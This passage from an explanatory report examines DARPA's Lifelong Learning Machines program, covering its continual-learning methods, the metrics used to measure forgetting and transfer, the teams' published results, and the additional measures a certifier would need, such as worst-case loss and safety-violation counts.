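where L is the library and s_t holds the numbers for task t. The group used one such method, DF-CNN, to recognize household objects, and another, LPG-FTW, to control a robot searching for them. When the robot learns a new task, the numbers for old tasks can stay as they are. But if training also changes L, then the weights for an old task, L s_A, change with it. Only a frozen library would keep the old skill exactly as tested, and then new experience couldn't improve the library.

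Another option is to add neurons. HRL's method, Probabilistic Program Neurogenesis, does this when progress on a new task stalls because the network is too small. It searches for how many neurons to add, and where, to get good accuracy with the smallest network. In HRL's experiment, the existing network scored about 40% on a new task. Adding neurons, typically 12 to 17 in the first layer, raised accuracy to 87.7%, close to the original network's 87.4% on the old task. A conventional genetic algorithm reached 87.6%, but took about five minutes to find solutions as good as those HRL's search found in two.

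Adding neurons can preserve old behavior exactly if the old weights stay fixed and the new neurons do not feed into the old outputs. The old part then computes the same function as when it was tested. The system must still choose which part to use, and it could choose the wrong skill even if that skill works correctly.

This arrangement lets a certifier bound d. Suppose the developer runs 3,000 independently sampled inputs from the tested conditions through the updated system, and the system sends every one to the old part. By the rule of three, d is then below about 0.1% with 95% confidence, so the failure rate can have risen by no more than that. The check doesn't require knowing the correct output for any input, so it takes much less work than repeating the original tests. It covers only the old tasks, so the new skill needs its own tests.

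The drawback is that the network grows as it learns new tasks. HRL's network grew by less than 2% for one task, but at 2% of the original size per task, 50 tasks would double it. With limited memory, developers would eventually have to merge or delete parts of the network, and the method could then no longer guarantee that old skills are preserved exactly.

### Deciding when to learn

Teledyne's Uncertainty-Modulated Learning (UML) compares what the system expects with what it observes, and uses the mismatch to control learning. Aguilar-Simon and colleagues modeled it on acetylcholine, a brain chemical involved in attention and learning that appears to signal uncertainty. When uncertainty is low, the system makes lasting adjustments to what it knows. When it is high, the system adjusts its processing and examines the input again, because the input may just be noisy. When it is very high,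 the system protects its existing knowledge and stores the input as something new, sometimes after a single example. The calculation can run 2,000 times a second on an ordinary processor.

UML depends heavily on the quality of its inputs. Baker and colleagues note that it worked well on the output of image networks already trained on large collections. They also note that it tells tasks apart by their context, so each task needs a sufficiently different context. A wet road and a road covered in thin ice may look the same to a camera, so the system could treat them as one task. The system may also reinforce an error if its uncertainty is low when it is wrong.

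SRI worked on when its Eigentask system should sleep, the phase in which it consolidates what it has learned. An earlier version slept on a schedule that engineers set by hand. A later version slept when it detected a statistical change in its observations. Performance maintenance rose from −5.68 to −0.53 in tests with one long block per task, and from −5.40 to −1.93 in tests with pairs of tasks. Baker and colleagues call the improvement significant, but the standard error they give for the −0.53 is 4.49, nearly as large as the gain. In the long-block tests, a plain learner without Eigentask scored −3.41, better than Eigentask on its fixed schedule.

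A certifier would have to treat the change detector as safety-relevant. If a lens fogs over slowly, for example, the detector may never register a change, and the system would not consolidate when it should.

### What better retention cost

When L2M teams improved retention, their systems often learned more slowly. The table shows four comparisons from Baker and colleagues. Sample efficiency measures how quickly a system learns relative to a single-task expert, and a value of 1 means they learn equally fast.

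| Team and change | Performance maintenance | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, object recognition: DF-CNN instead of META-KFO | −20.81 → −0.44 | 3.40 → 1.61 |
| Pennsylvania, object search: further tuning of LPG-FTW | −14.0 → 4.4 | 1.88 → 0.83 |
| HRL, driving: penalty reduced to 10% | −2.73 → 0.26 | 7.07 → 3.23 |
| Teledyne, drone: memory-consolidation component removed | 0.56 → 1.68 | 2.74 → 2.33 |

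META-KFO, in the first row, trains a network to adapt quickly. It learned about twice as fast as DF-CNN but forgot far more, and far less predictably. The standard deviation of its performance maintenance was 15.22, compared with 1.12 for DF-CNN. The Pennsylvania group chose DF-CNN for its stability. A certifier would probably make the same choice, and DF-CNN's narrower spread matters as much as its better average.

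The tuned version of LPG-FTW had an average score of 4.4, which suggests improvement over a lifetime, but the standard deviation was 11.3. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, about a third of lifetimes would still show net forgetting. The system also reached only 88% of the performance of single-task experts.

In HRL's tests, a weaker penalty on change went with better retention, a counterintuitive result that the team had predicted. Each task came in short blocks, so the system had often learned a task only poorly by the time the penalty took effect, and a strong penalty then preserved the poor version. The evidence for better retention was borderline (p = 0.055 over 15 matched lifetimes), but the slowdown in learning was clear. Relative performance also improved, from 1.57 to 2.07 times that of single-task experts.

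HRL later changed its system to consolidate a task only after performance passed a minimum level. In the grid-world tests that followed, retention was better with short blocks (−4.32) than with long ones (−9.39), the opposite of the pattern in the driving tests. Pilly thinks the new condition was responsible, but the tasks had also changed.

Teledyne's result also shows that a component's name can be a poor guide to its effect. Removing the component meant to consolidate memory improved retention but reduced forward transfer, the benefit to later tasks, from 11.69 to 10.47.

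Across the program's results, the trade-off between keeping old skills and learning new ones was weak. Baker and colleagues found a correlation of −0.25 between performance maintenance and sample efficiency, and only 0.06 between performance maintenance and forward transfer, which they treat as the measure of plasticity. So a certifier can't count on a stiffer penalty or slower learning to make the system forget less.

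### Work since the program

DARPA's follow-on effort, Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning (ShELL), moved from single learners to groups that exchange what they learn. Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*, spread 102 image-classification tasks over a group of agents. Each agent has the same large, fixed part and small modules for particular tasks. The agents learn in parallel, then share their modules along with summaries that help the receiver decide when to use each one. Sharing modules suits certification better than sharing changes to a whole network, because a fleet owner could test each module before any vehicle switches it on. The summaries also need testing, since they affect which module handles an input.

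Other researchers looked more closely at how networks lose the ability to learn as training continues, a problem that L2M's fairly short lifetimes were unlikely to expose. HRL's longest test lifetimes, for example, had 54 short learning blocks. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on long sequences of tasks, including thousands that required telling two kinds of image apart. Standard methods deteriorated until they learned no better than a shallow network.

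Dohare and colleagues prevented the decline with continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting a small fraction of little-used neurons to random values. The method raises the same concern as EWC's averaged importance, because a neuron that is rarely useful may handle a rare emergency, and resetting it would erase what it had learned.

Much of the newer work concerns language models, and some of it again uses sparse changes. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave a model a large table of memory slots and updated only the slots that the new facts activated unusually strongly. After the model learned the new facts, its score on a test of older knowledge fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they retrained all the weights and 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains small add-on matrices.

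*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al., 2025) found that the best predictor of forgetting it tested was how far a model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from those of the original model. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, moved them less than training on supplied answers, and the model forgot less. A developer can measure this shift without data from the old tasks, so it could help decide which updates need the most testing. But the predictor is statistical, and a small shift on the new task does not rule out a large change in the model's behavior in some old situation.

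## Measuring what a learning system keeps and gains

Few of the program's learning methods guarantee that a system will keep its old skills, so someone has to keep testing those skills as it learns. L2M's five teams worked in different simulators and scored their systems on different scales, which made a common test hard to design. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022) sets out the procedure and measures that the program adopted.

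### How to run the test

The tester first chooses the tasks and a score for each. A task is a skill that the system must learn, and a variant is a version of the task different enough that the system must learn it separately. Pilly describes the three tasks in HRL's driving tests: driving a car in the correct lane at midday, riding a motorcycle in the correct lane at dusk, and riding a motorcycle in the opposite lane at night. Each task had a dry variant and a rainy one. The score for a drive was its total reward, which rose with progress and speed in the designated lane and fell after a collision.

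The rest of the procedure has seven steps:

1. Save the system as it stands at fielding, so that every lifetime can start from an identical copy.
2. Train single-task experts from the same copy, each on one variant, until they stop improving. HRL trained ten for each.
3. Turn learning off and score the system on every variant. This is an evaluation block, and HRL's had 25 drives per variant.
4. Turn learning on and let the system practice one variant. This is a learning block.
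5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the system has had all its practice, then finish with an evaluation block.
6. Run more lifetimes with the variants in other orders.
7. Rescale the scores to a common range, compute the five measures for each lifetime, and compare their averages with the thresholds.

The tester trains the experts first because their learning speed sets the length of the learning blocks. In "condensed" order, each variant gets one block, which lasts three-quarters of the time an expert needs to reach 99% of its final level. In "dispersed" order, each variant gets three blocks of a third that length, and the tester reshuffles the variants for each round. Condensed order mostly tests memory over a long gap, while dispersed order tests how well the system copes with frequent change. HRL's condensed blocks lasted 46,080 time steps of 50 milliseconds, so all the practice in one lifetime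 came to less than four hours of simulated driving.

Testers can use public software for much of this. Johns Hopkins APL lists both L2Metrics and TELLA, which runs the task sequences. In the program's month-21 tests, TELLA gave every team the same sequences, which made the results easier to compare.

### The five measures

E(t, n) is the score on task t in the evaluation block that follows learning block n. E(t, 0) is the score before any learning.

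| Measure | Formula for one task | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | E(t, n) − E(t, m), where m is the latest practice on t and n is a later block | 0 |
| Forward transfer | E(t, n) / E(t, n − 1), when the system has not yet practiced t | 1 |
| Backward transfer | E(t, n) / E(t, n − 1), when the system practiced t earlier | 1 |
| Relative performance | total score during practice on t / an expert's total over the same amount of practice | 1 |
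| Sample efficiency | (V / V*) × (K* / K) | 1 |

In the last row, V is the system's peak score while practicing t, and K is the amount of practice it took to reach that score. V* and K* are the expert's values. For both kinds of transfer, block n is practice on another task, and only the first occasion counts for each pair of tasks. The tester averages each measure over tasks or pairs of tasks to get one number per lifetime. Higher values are better for all five measures.

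A system at the thresholds forgets nothing and learns each task as well as an expert trained only on that task. Baker and colleagues call this standard "perfection" and accept that it can be too harsh. DARPA's targets were higher still. For HRL's month-15 tests, they were 6 for performance maintenance, 3 for forward transfer, 2 for backward transfer, 1.9 for relative performance and 2.4 for sample efficiency. The backward transfer target is odd because it requires new learning to double the score on an old task. On a scale of about 100 points, a score of 80 can't double, so a system could reach the target only on tasks it had learned poorly.

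None of the five measures includes memory or computing time, although Baker and colleagues made limited resources one of their three conditions for lifelong learning. They did roughly estimate that early versions of the teams' systems took between 1.27 and 2.53 times as long per learning experience when learning several tasks as when learning one.

### An example with two tasks

Suppose a system learns task A and then task B, with these evaluation scores:

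| Evaluation block | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 25 | 20 |
| After learning A | 80 | 30 |
| After learning B | 72 | 76 |

Performance maintenance is 72 − 80 = −8, because the score on A fell eight points while the system learned B. Backward transfer from B to A is the ratio of the same two scores, 72/80 = 0.9. Forward transfer from A to B is 30/20 = 1.5, because learning A raised the score on B from 20 to 30 before the system had practiced B.

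The other two measures, relative performance and sample efficiency, require learning curves. Suppose the system averaged 60 while practicing B and an expert averaged 50 over the same amount of practice. Relative performance on B is then 60/50 = 1.2. If the system peaked at 76 after 2,000 learning experiences and the expert peaked at 80 after 4,000, sample efficiency is (76/80) × (4,000/2,000) = 1.9. This is above 1 despite the system's lower peak because the system reached its peak in half as many experiences.

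A real test is messier than this example, which has one lifetime, one task order, no variants, no noise, and scores already on a common scale. A full calculation would also average relative performance and sample efficiency over both tasks, then repeat everything for lifetimes in which B came first.

### How the measures go wrong

Forward transfer is calculated by dividing by the system's score on a task it has never practiced, which is often close to zero. HRL's month-12 system got an average forward transfer of 383 in tests where two tasks alternated. A later comparison in Pilly's report gives 27 for the same system on the same test, probably because the team had changed how it rescaled the scores. Suppose a score rises from 0.1 to 38.3, a ratio of 383. If the tester adds one point to every score, the ratio becomes 39.3/1.1, or about 36, though the system has not changed. Relative performance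 was 1.07 in the first comparison and 0.97 in the second, which turned a pass into a fail.

New and colleagues repaired the ratio by replacing it with a contrast:

Contrast(a, b) = (a − b) / (a + b)

Here a is the later score and b the earlier one. The contrast stays between −1 and 1 if neither score is negative, and its threshold is 0 instead of 1. The jump from 0.1 to 38.3 gives 0.99 on the original scale and 0.95 on the shifted one. In the two-task example, forward transfer becomes 0.2 and backward transfer about −0.05. HRL used contrasts in its month-21 tests, while Baker and colleagues published ratios because people find them easier to interpret. The contrast also has a weakness, since any rise from exactly zero gives 1, whether the new score is 0.1 or 80.

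Rescaling can also remove the evidence that matters most for safety. New and colleagues suggest raising every score below the 10th percentile to the 10th-percentile value, and lowering the top scores in the same way, to keep outliers from dominating. If a car crashes on 5% of its drives, those drives may then get the same score as drives that were poor but didn't end in a crash.

Gradual losses can also look small. When tasks come in dispersed order, performance maintenance compares each score with the one after the latest practice, so the baseline moves. Suppose a skill falls from 80 to 76, practice stops the decline without reversing it, and this happens twice more. The skill ends at 68, but performance maintenance is only −4. Backward transfer has a similar problem because it is calculated over one learning block at a time. If ten new tasks each take a point off a skill that began at 80,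 every ratio is about 0.99 even though the skill ends at 70. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.33, although Baker and colleagues had expected them to agree closely.

A system that learns nothing would score 0 for performance maintenance and 1 for both kinds of transfer, which are exactly the threshold values. Baker and colleagues included such runs in their results. Relative performance should reveal them, provided the expert performs well. From month 12, HRL's experts had the same architecture as the system under test. This isolates the effect of learning several tasks, but it also means that a weak design is compared with weak experts.

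To measure sample efficiency, the tester must decide when learning has leveled off, which is hard when learning curves are noisy. The formula uses the highest point of the smoothed curve. Suppose a system reaches 79 after 1,000 experiences, stays near that level, and peaks at 80 after 9,000. If an expert peaks at 80 after 3,000 experiences, the system's sample efficiency is 0.33, but it would have been about 3 if the system had never exceeded 79.

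The evaluators dropped a sixth measure, Performance Recovery, which was meant to show whether a system gets faster at regaining a lost skill. They counted the experiences needed to return to the previous level in each learning block, fitted a line through the counts, and reversed the sign of its slope. Recovery times of 900, 600 and 300 would give a score of 300. When a system never recovered, they recorded the length of the block plus one, so a system that failed to recover in every 1,000-experience block would get 1,001 each time and a score of 0. A system that recovered in ten experiences every time would also score 0. Noise also made each recovery time uncertain, which made the fitted slope less reliable. The loss of this measure matters to a certifier because none of the remaining ones directly shows how long a system stays impaired after its conditions change.

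Averaging hides bad lifetimes even when every score is valid. If 19 lifetimes each gain two points on old tasks and the twentieth loses 38, average performance maintenance is 0. Averaging within a lifetime can also hide a large loss on one task, such as when one task loses 30 points and five others gain six each.

### How researchers measure retention now

Many academic papers use simpler measures. BeGin's *Metrics for CL*, the documentation for a continual-learning software package, defines average performance as the mean score over all tasks at the end of the sequence. Average forgetting compares each task's final score with its score right after the system learned it. In the two-task example, BeGin's formula gives −4 rather than −8 because it divides by the total number of tasks, including the last one, which the system has had no chance to forget. A certifier comparing "forgetting" figures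 from two suppliers would need both formulas.

Some benchmarks select which saved version of a system to score after training. *LIBERO* (2023), a benchmark for robot learning, uses the best version saved during training on each task. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but it leaves out any decline after that version. The score would describe a fielded robot only if the robot selected its version in the same way.

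Evaluations of agents built on language models often report a single success rate. *LifelongAgentBench* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gave agents long sequences of tasks in a strict order and put records of recent successes into the model's prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the success rate on database tasks rose from 19% with no records to 78% with 64. On operating-system tasks, it peaked at 50% with four or 16 records and fell to 42% with 32, slightly below the 43% with none. These results show that more experience can hurt performance, but a success rate alone can't show which earlier skills got worse.

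Some work from 2026 reports details that L2M's averages leave out. For example, Liu and colleagues report retention for every earlier task, and Pusch and colleagues record the drops in performance after a change of task. Both kinds of detail are closer to what a certifier needs, although neither is a measure of safety.

### What a certifier should add

L2M's measures were good tools for improving a design. Someone deciding whether to approve it would need at least three more numbers, starting with the worst loss on each task:

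W(t) = the largest value of E(t, 0) − E(t, n) in any lifetime

The baseline here is the score at approval, so it can't drift. For a skill the system learns later, the baseline would be the score when someone accepted that skill for use. The tester should use the original scores, without raising the lowest ones. Then, if the worst loss in 300 lifetimes is 12 points, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of similar lifetimes contain a larger measured loss. With the 100 lifetimes in HRL's month-21 tests, the limit would be about 3%.

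W(t) covers only the moments when someone tests the system, and De Lange and colleagues showed how much infrequent testing can miss. Testing after every learning step would take a lot of computation. A dispersed lifetime in HRL's driving tests already had 2,850 evaluation drives, which could take up to six times as many time steps as the learning itself. It would take less computation to test often just after conditions change, when sudden drops are most likely, and less often after that.

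The certifier also needs a count of the safety violations that occur while the system is learning. Only two metrics, relative performance and sample efficiency, use data from the learning blocks. HRL's reward combined safety with progress, so a car could offset an extra collision by driving farther and faster on other trips. The simulator already registered collisions, because each one ended the drive, so a tester would only have to report them separately.

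The same count should include riding in the wrong lane. HRL's system received no task labels, so on dry roads its motorcycle had to distinguish dusk from night by the light alone. It was supposed to keep to the correct lane at dusk and use the opposite lane at night. A mistake would put a real rider in front of oncoming traffic, but in an average reward it would look much like slow driving.

"Learn burn", the measure that HRL paired with safe adaptation, would not fill this gap. New and colleagues define it as the slope of the learning curve after a change divided by the average slope over the lifetime, so it measures how fast a system learns, not what it hits while learning. They also say that a value below one shows fast learning, but under that formula it seems to show slower learning than average.

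The last addition is an absolute minimum score for every task. Baker and colleagues recommend a simple threshold in each environment for judging whether a system has learned anything. For approval, the threshold would have to mark acceptable performance in units that people can judge, such as the share of drives completed without a collision. It should apply to every variant in every evaluation block. If the minimum were 75, the system in the two-task example would fail because its score on task A fell to 72. A system whose score on A fell from 95 to 80 would pass, even though its performance maintenance of −15 is nearly twice as bad.

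An expert's score is a poor substitute for such a minimum. *System Design for an Integrated Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022), on SRI's StarCraft system, comes closer to one than the five measures do. It compares the system's reward with the final reward of a single-task expert, which stays fixed during the system's lifetime. But if a driving expert crashes on one drive in ten, a system can match it and still be unfit for the road.

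## What the program's own tests showed

The five teams evaluated their complete systems several times in the second phase of L2M, from month 9 to month 21. The teams ran the lifetimes themselves, and APL calculated the official scores from the runs they submitted. The table shows the latest scores that Baker and colleagues published for each system. The number after each ± sign is the standard deviation across lifetimes. The threshold is 0 for performance maintenance and 1 for the other four measures.

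| Team and test | Performance maintenance | Backward transfer | Forward transfer | Sample efficiency | Relative performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, object recognition | −0.44 ± 1.12 | 0.99 ± 0.02 | 1.01 ± 0.09 | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 1.94 ± 0.26 |
| Pennsylvania, object search | 4.4 ± 11.3 | 1.11 ± 0.07 | 3.11 ± 2.36 | 0.83 ± 0.03 | 0.88 ± 0.03 |
| Teledyne, drone | 0.56 ± 0.98 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 11.69 ± 0.47 | 2.74 ± 1.70 | 1.03 ± 0.04 |
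| HRL, driving, long blocks | −0.24 ± 5.73 | 1.19 ± 0.26 | 10.02 ± 4.92 | 10.02 ± 13.88 | 2.49 ± 1.31 |
| HRL, driving, short blocks | −2.21 ± 3.16 | 1.10 ± 0.15 | 10.71 ± 2.78 | 6.25 ± 3.12 | 1.85 ± 0.71 |
| Argonne, L2Explorer | −4 ± 11 | 2.3 ± 1.6 | 4.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 0.6 | 1.2 ± 0.6 |
| Argonne, Roundworld | 15 ± 10 | 2.7 ± 2.1 | 4.2 ± 1.6 | 5.8 ± 1 | 5 ± 3.4 |
| SRI, StarCraft, long blocks | −3.05 ± 1.76 | 1.0 ± 0.03 | 1.42 ± 0.11 | 16.18 ± 5.19 | 1.17 ± 0.11 |
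| SRI, StarCraft, two tasks alternating | −6.13 ± 7.31 | 0.87 ± 0.27 | 1.85 ± 1.38 | 5.89 ± 3.19 | 0.91 ± 0.13 |

Average forward transfer is above 1 in all nine rows, but six show some forgetting. The average losses are mostly a few points on a scale of about 100, so none of these systems forgot catastrophically on average.

Some of the transfer was easy to achieve because four of SRI's six task variants were battles with similar rewards, and the team expected even a plain learner to benefit from that. When only two tasks alternated, SRI's system performed worse than the single-task experts, and learning one task tended to damage performance on the other.

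### The drone that met every threshold

Teledyne's system met all five thresholds, and its scores on most measures varied little between lifetimes. Two passes were narrow. Backward transfer averaged 1.00, which means no change, and relative performance was only 3% above the experts. Aguilar-Simon and colleagues report that the system also beat two of DARPA's five higher targets. These were probably forward transfer and sample efficiency, if Teledyne had the same targets as HRL.

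The drone had to recognize emergency vehicles and traffic equipment such as stop signs. Until month 12, the team measured accuracy, with partial credit when the system answered "unknown". Those scores had become too high to show differences, so from month 15 the team measured precision, the share of the system's identifications that were correct. A drone that identifies nine stop signs correctly and overlooks a tenth has perfect precision, but a certifier would want to know about the missed sign. Because the measure changed, the final maintenance score of 0.56 is not directly comparable with the −17.52 from month 9, which also came from only three lifetimes.

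A system can also retain what it already knew and still learn new tasks poorly. In an earlier Teledyne experiment, the system was given a few examples of a new set of objects to recognize from the air. Its accuracy on three older sets stayed at 99.9%, 88.9% and 97.5%, but its accuracy on the new set rose from zero to only 42%.

### Progress in the robot search, and the effect of the simulator

The Pennsylvania group's search system improved more than any other. The robot had to use images from its head camera to find a given object, such as a chair or a sink, in a given home. At month 12, the system's performance maintenance was −60.1. The group had added an internal reward to help the robot carry knowledge from one search to the next, but the robot forgot most of what it had learned. By month 15, the group had switched to LPG-FTW, which builds each task's weights from a shared library, and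 the score had risen to −14.0. It reached 4.4 by month 18, after the group had searched for a better network design and tuned the system specifically to improve this measure.

The change of method therefore accounted for most of the gain. The size of the gain is uncertain because the samples were small. Baker and colleagues published t-values, which divide an average's distance from the threshold by its standard error. These imply that the −60.1 came from four lifetimes, and the later scores from about 12 and 11. The final 4.4 is not statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.17). The group also used a fixed curriculum of searches, so the tuning may have suited those tasks more than others. A certifier would want to see the result repeated in homes the developers had never used.

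LPG-FTW had done better relative to single-task experts in its original experiments than it did here. The Pennsylvania group suspected that the realistic simulator and the harder tasks explained the difference. Argonne saw a larger effect when it ran the same learning algorithm on the same tasks in two simulators. In Roundworld, with its simple objects and images, the system met every threshold and scored 15 for maintenance. In the more complex L2Explorer, its maintenance score fell to −4 and its relative performance from 5 to 1.2. Real buildings and roads are more complex than either simulator, so a certifier should expect scores to change again outside simulation, quite possibly for the worse.

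### How many thresholds the systems met

Baker and colleagues compared 18 configurations with the five thresholds. Each configuration was one version of a system on one schedule or in one simulator. By their count, 52 of the 90 results met or exceeded the threshold. Thirteen configurations met the threshold for forward transfer, but only three met the one for performance maintenance: Argonne's system in Roundworld and two versions of Teledyne's system.

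A table caption in the same paper gives 45 out of 85. A total of 85 would fit 17 configurations, so the caption may come from an earlier draft. Neither count quite matches the table's p-values, which are meant to be the probability of getting an average at least that far above the threshold if the true value were exactly at the threshold. In the table, 49 results have an average above the threshold and a p-value below 0.05. These are the same 13 passes for forward transfer and three for maintenance, plus 14 for sample efficiency, ten for relative performance and nine for backward transfer.

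Anyone using the p-values has to check them against the averages. HRL's −2.21 correctly has a p-value of 1.00, but the Pennsylvania search system's −60.1 has a p-value of 0.006. The Pennsylvania t-value is negative, so the calculation seems to have tested whether the score was below the threshold rather than above it. Eleven of the Pennsylvania results have this problem, and a reader who counted every p-value below 0.05 as a pass would find 60 passes instead of 49.

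The figure of 52 out of 90 is also not the program's success rate, because the 18 configurations include early versions that the teams later replaced and versions they deliberately weakened to see what a component did. Among the nine configurations in the table above, 29 of 45 results pass by the stricter count. Only two of those passes are for performance maintenance, so dropping the older versions improves the overall pass rate but not the result on forgetting.

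### HRL's headline figures

HRL's reported results were about 25% above DARPA's target for performance, about 7.5 times its target for learning efficiency and about 3.5 times its target for forward transfer. Pilly's summary of the work presents these figures as improvements over single-task experts, but a later passage in the report makes clear that they are comparisons with the targets. At month 18, relative performance was 2.37 against a target of 1.9 (25% higher), and sample efficiency was 18.17 against a target of 2.4 (about 7.6 times as high).

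The system earned 2.37 times the experts' total reward over the same amount of practice, a better result than the summary suggests. Both were still learning during that period, so the figure doesn't mean the system drove more than twice as well as a fully trained expert. The sample efficiency figure is less solid than it looks, because its standard deviation of 19.08 is larger than its average. Since the score is rarely negative, a few lifetimes must have scored extremely high, and the typical lifetime probably scored well below 18.

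The summary omits the two targets that HRL missed, both of which concern old skills. A buyer who read only the summary would know that the system learned quickly, but not how well it remembered. Performance maintenance was −1.92 against a target of 6, and backward transfer was 1.06 against a target of 2. Since month 15, backward transfer had fallen from 1.19, while sample efficiency had more than doubled.

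### The month-21 test

For the final evaluation, all the teams moved to MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. In its six tasks, each with three variants, the agent had to cross a maze, get around lava, dodge moving obstacles, fetch a key, unlock a door, or unlock a door and reach a goal behind it. The agent saw a seven-by-seven patch of squares, with each object coded as numbers instead of an image.

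HRL ran 100 lifetimes with long blocks and 100 with short ones, and compared its system with a learner that had none of the lifelong-learning components. The system tested was a reduced version, without the reflexes and instincts meant for safe adaptation. The table gives the averages that Pilly reports. It shows both kinds of transfer as contrasts, where zero means no effect.

| Measure | HRL, long blocks | Plain learner, long blocks | HRL, short blocks | Plain learner, short blocks |
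|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance maintenance | −9.39 | −33.51 | −4.32 | −20.97 |
| Forward transfer | 0.014 | −0.009 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Backward transfer | −0.013 | −0.060 | −0.007 | −0.029 |
| Relative performance | 2.47 | 2.31 | 2.20 | 2.86 |
| Sample efficiency | 17.46 | 16.04 | 20.20 | 21.13 |

HRL's methods cut forgetting by more than two-thirds on both schedules. This is probably the strongest evidence from HRL's tests that its methods help a system remember, because HRL's system and the plain learner went through the same 100 task orders and the difference is far too large to be chance. The plain learner also forgot most in the lifetimes in which it had learned most, a pattern HRL's system did not show.

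The system still forgot, however. If its scores were roughly normally distributed, about 96% of lifetimes with long blocks ended with a net loss. When blocks were short, the better memory came with significantly worse relative performance than the plain learner's. Forward transfer nearly disappeared, with a contrast of 0.014, which corresponds to an improvement of about 3%, compared with a tenfold improvement in the driving tests. Starting scores close to zero had inflated the driving ratio, but the tasks and inputs had also changed, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop was real. After the evaluation, HRL added two more components, and performance maintenance improved to −6.55.

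### One lifetime in five

HRL's driving system came very close to the maintenance threshold, with an average of −0.24 over 33 lifetimes with long blocks. Someone deciding whether to approve a particular car needs to know about the spread as well. The standard deviation was 5.73, so a loss of five points is only 0.83 standard deviations below the average:

(−5 − (−0.24)) / 5.73 ≈ −0.83

If the results were normally distributed, about 20% of the lifetimes, or about seven of the 33, would have lost more than five points.

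Running more lifetimes would reduce the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the average, but not this spread. The standard error here is 5.73/√33, or about 1.0. Pilly labels several of the month-18 spreads as standard errors, but Baker and colleagues call the same 5.73 a standard deviation, and their t-values confirm it. If 5.73 were a standard error, the spread across lifetimes would be almost six times as large.

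A schedule with a worse average can have less risk of a large loss. With short blocks, HRL's system averaged −2.21, with a standard deviation of only 3.16. If scores are again assumed to be normally distributed, about 0.7% of those lifetimes would lose more than ten points, compared with 4.4% of the lifetimes with long blocks. A certifier worried about large losses would therefore prefer short blocks, despite their lower average. These estimates depend heavily on the normal assumption, which is least reliable for rare, extreme values, so the individual scores of the 63 lifetimes would be much more useful.

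A maintenance score near zero may also mean that the system had learned little that it could forget. One of HRL's tasks was to ride a motorcycle in the opposite lane, but the simulator always placed the vehicle in the right-hand lane. Pilly notes that the visual differences between tasks did not lead the system to explore enough to switch lanes.

### A hundred orders out of six quadrillion

The 18 task variants in the month-21 test can occur in 18! orders, or about 6.4 × 10¹⁵. With long blocks, each lifetime used one order, so HRL tried about one in every 64 trillion possible orders. With short blocks, the system went through the variants three times, in a separately shuffled order each time, which allows about 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ possible lifetimes.

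Sampling only a tiny fraction of the possible orders hardly affects the precision of the average, which depends on how many orders were randomly sampled, as in an opinion poll. The standard error of the −9.39 is about 0.55, so the true average over all orders is probably within 1.1 points of it. HRL can reasonably claim to know how much its system forgets on average in these grid worlds when the order is random.

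The sample also covers most direct effects of one variant on the next. One variant can immediately follow another in 306 ways. Any given pair appears in a random order with probability 1/18, so the chance that 100 orders all miss it is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%, and HRL would expect to miss only about one of the 306 pairs. Any given sequence of three variants in a row appears with probability 1/306, so 100 orders would miss about 72% of these sequences. The test therefore probably never produced a harmful effect that needs three particular experiences in succession.

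Rare failures are even harder to find. If one order in 1,000 causes severe forgetting, a hundred random lifetimes would miss all such orders about 90% of the time. Even if HRL had seen no severe forgetting, by the rule of three it could still affect up to about 3% of orders, or some 190 trillion. Adding the other teams' lifetimes would not cover more orders, because every team received the same sequences.

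Fielded systems don't encounter conditions in random order. Snow follows autumn rain, and a delivery vehicle may drive the same route for months before its owner moves it to another city. A certifier would want the test to include many lifetimes with orders like these and some designed to cause forgetting, but random sampling gives no extra weight to either kind.

### No score for safety

None of the program's five measures covers safety and monitoring, the fifth of the core capabilities that Siegelmann set out in 2018. Baker and colleagues use performance maintenance to assess continuous learning, the two transfer measures to assess transfer and adaptation, and the other two to assess scalability. A system could pass all five while repeatedly breaking a safety limit, provided its average score held up.

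HRL's month-9 driving test shows how this could happen. The car earned one point for each meter of progress toward its destination and lost five points for a collision, which also ended the drive. Leaving aside the smaller terms for speed and lane keeping, a car that covered 200 meters and then crashed would score 195, while one that drove 180 meters safely before time ran out would score 180. The month-21 tasks had a similar problem, because collisions with lava and moving obstacles lowered the reward but were not scored separately.

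Without a safety measure, the teams also couldn't tell whether their safety features justified any loss in performance. HRL made its driving system more reflexive for month 18. It also enlarged another component, which it expected would raise relative performance, but relative performance did not rise. Pilly suggests that maximizing safety through reflexes may have slowed learning. If so, the scores reflected the slower learning but not the safety benefit, because none of the five measures counted the collisions that the reflexes prevented.

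An early Teledyne experiment came closer to what a certifier needs. The drone learned whether to count, avoid or ignore each object it saw, depending partly on its altitude. The team tested the system on each example just before training it on that example, so the results measure performance during learning. The system chose "avoid" for 78% of the objects it should have avoided, "unknown" for 12% and "ignore" for 10%. After learning, overall accuracy was 99.1%.

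The 10% is a simple measure of safety, because a drone that ignores an obstacle may fly into it. The 12% is relevant to monitoring. When the system failed to recognize that it should avoid an object, it flagged its own uncertainty a little more than half the time. L2M's later evaluations scored old skills in frozen test blocks, which would have captured something like the 99.1% but missed the errors made along the way.

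### What the evaluation was for

L2M's researchers could fairly object that these criticisms hold a basic research program to a certifier's standards. The evaluators wanted to understand the strengths and weaknesses of very different systems, and they set thresholds that allowed no forgetting. HRL's −0.24 therefore counts as forgetting, although few drivers would notice an average loss of a quarter of a point. The evaluators also could not know in advance whether a system could learn a given sequence of tasks at all.

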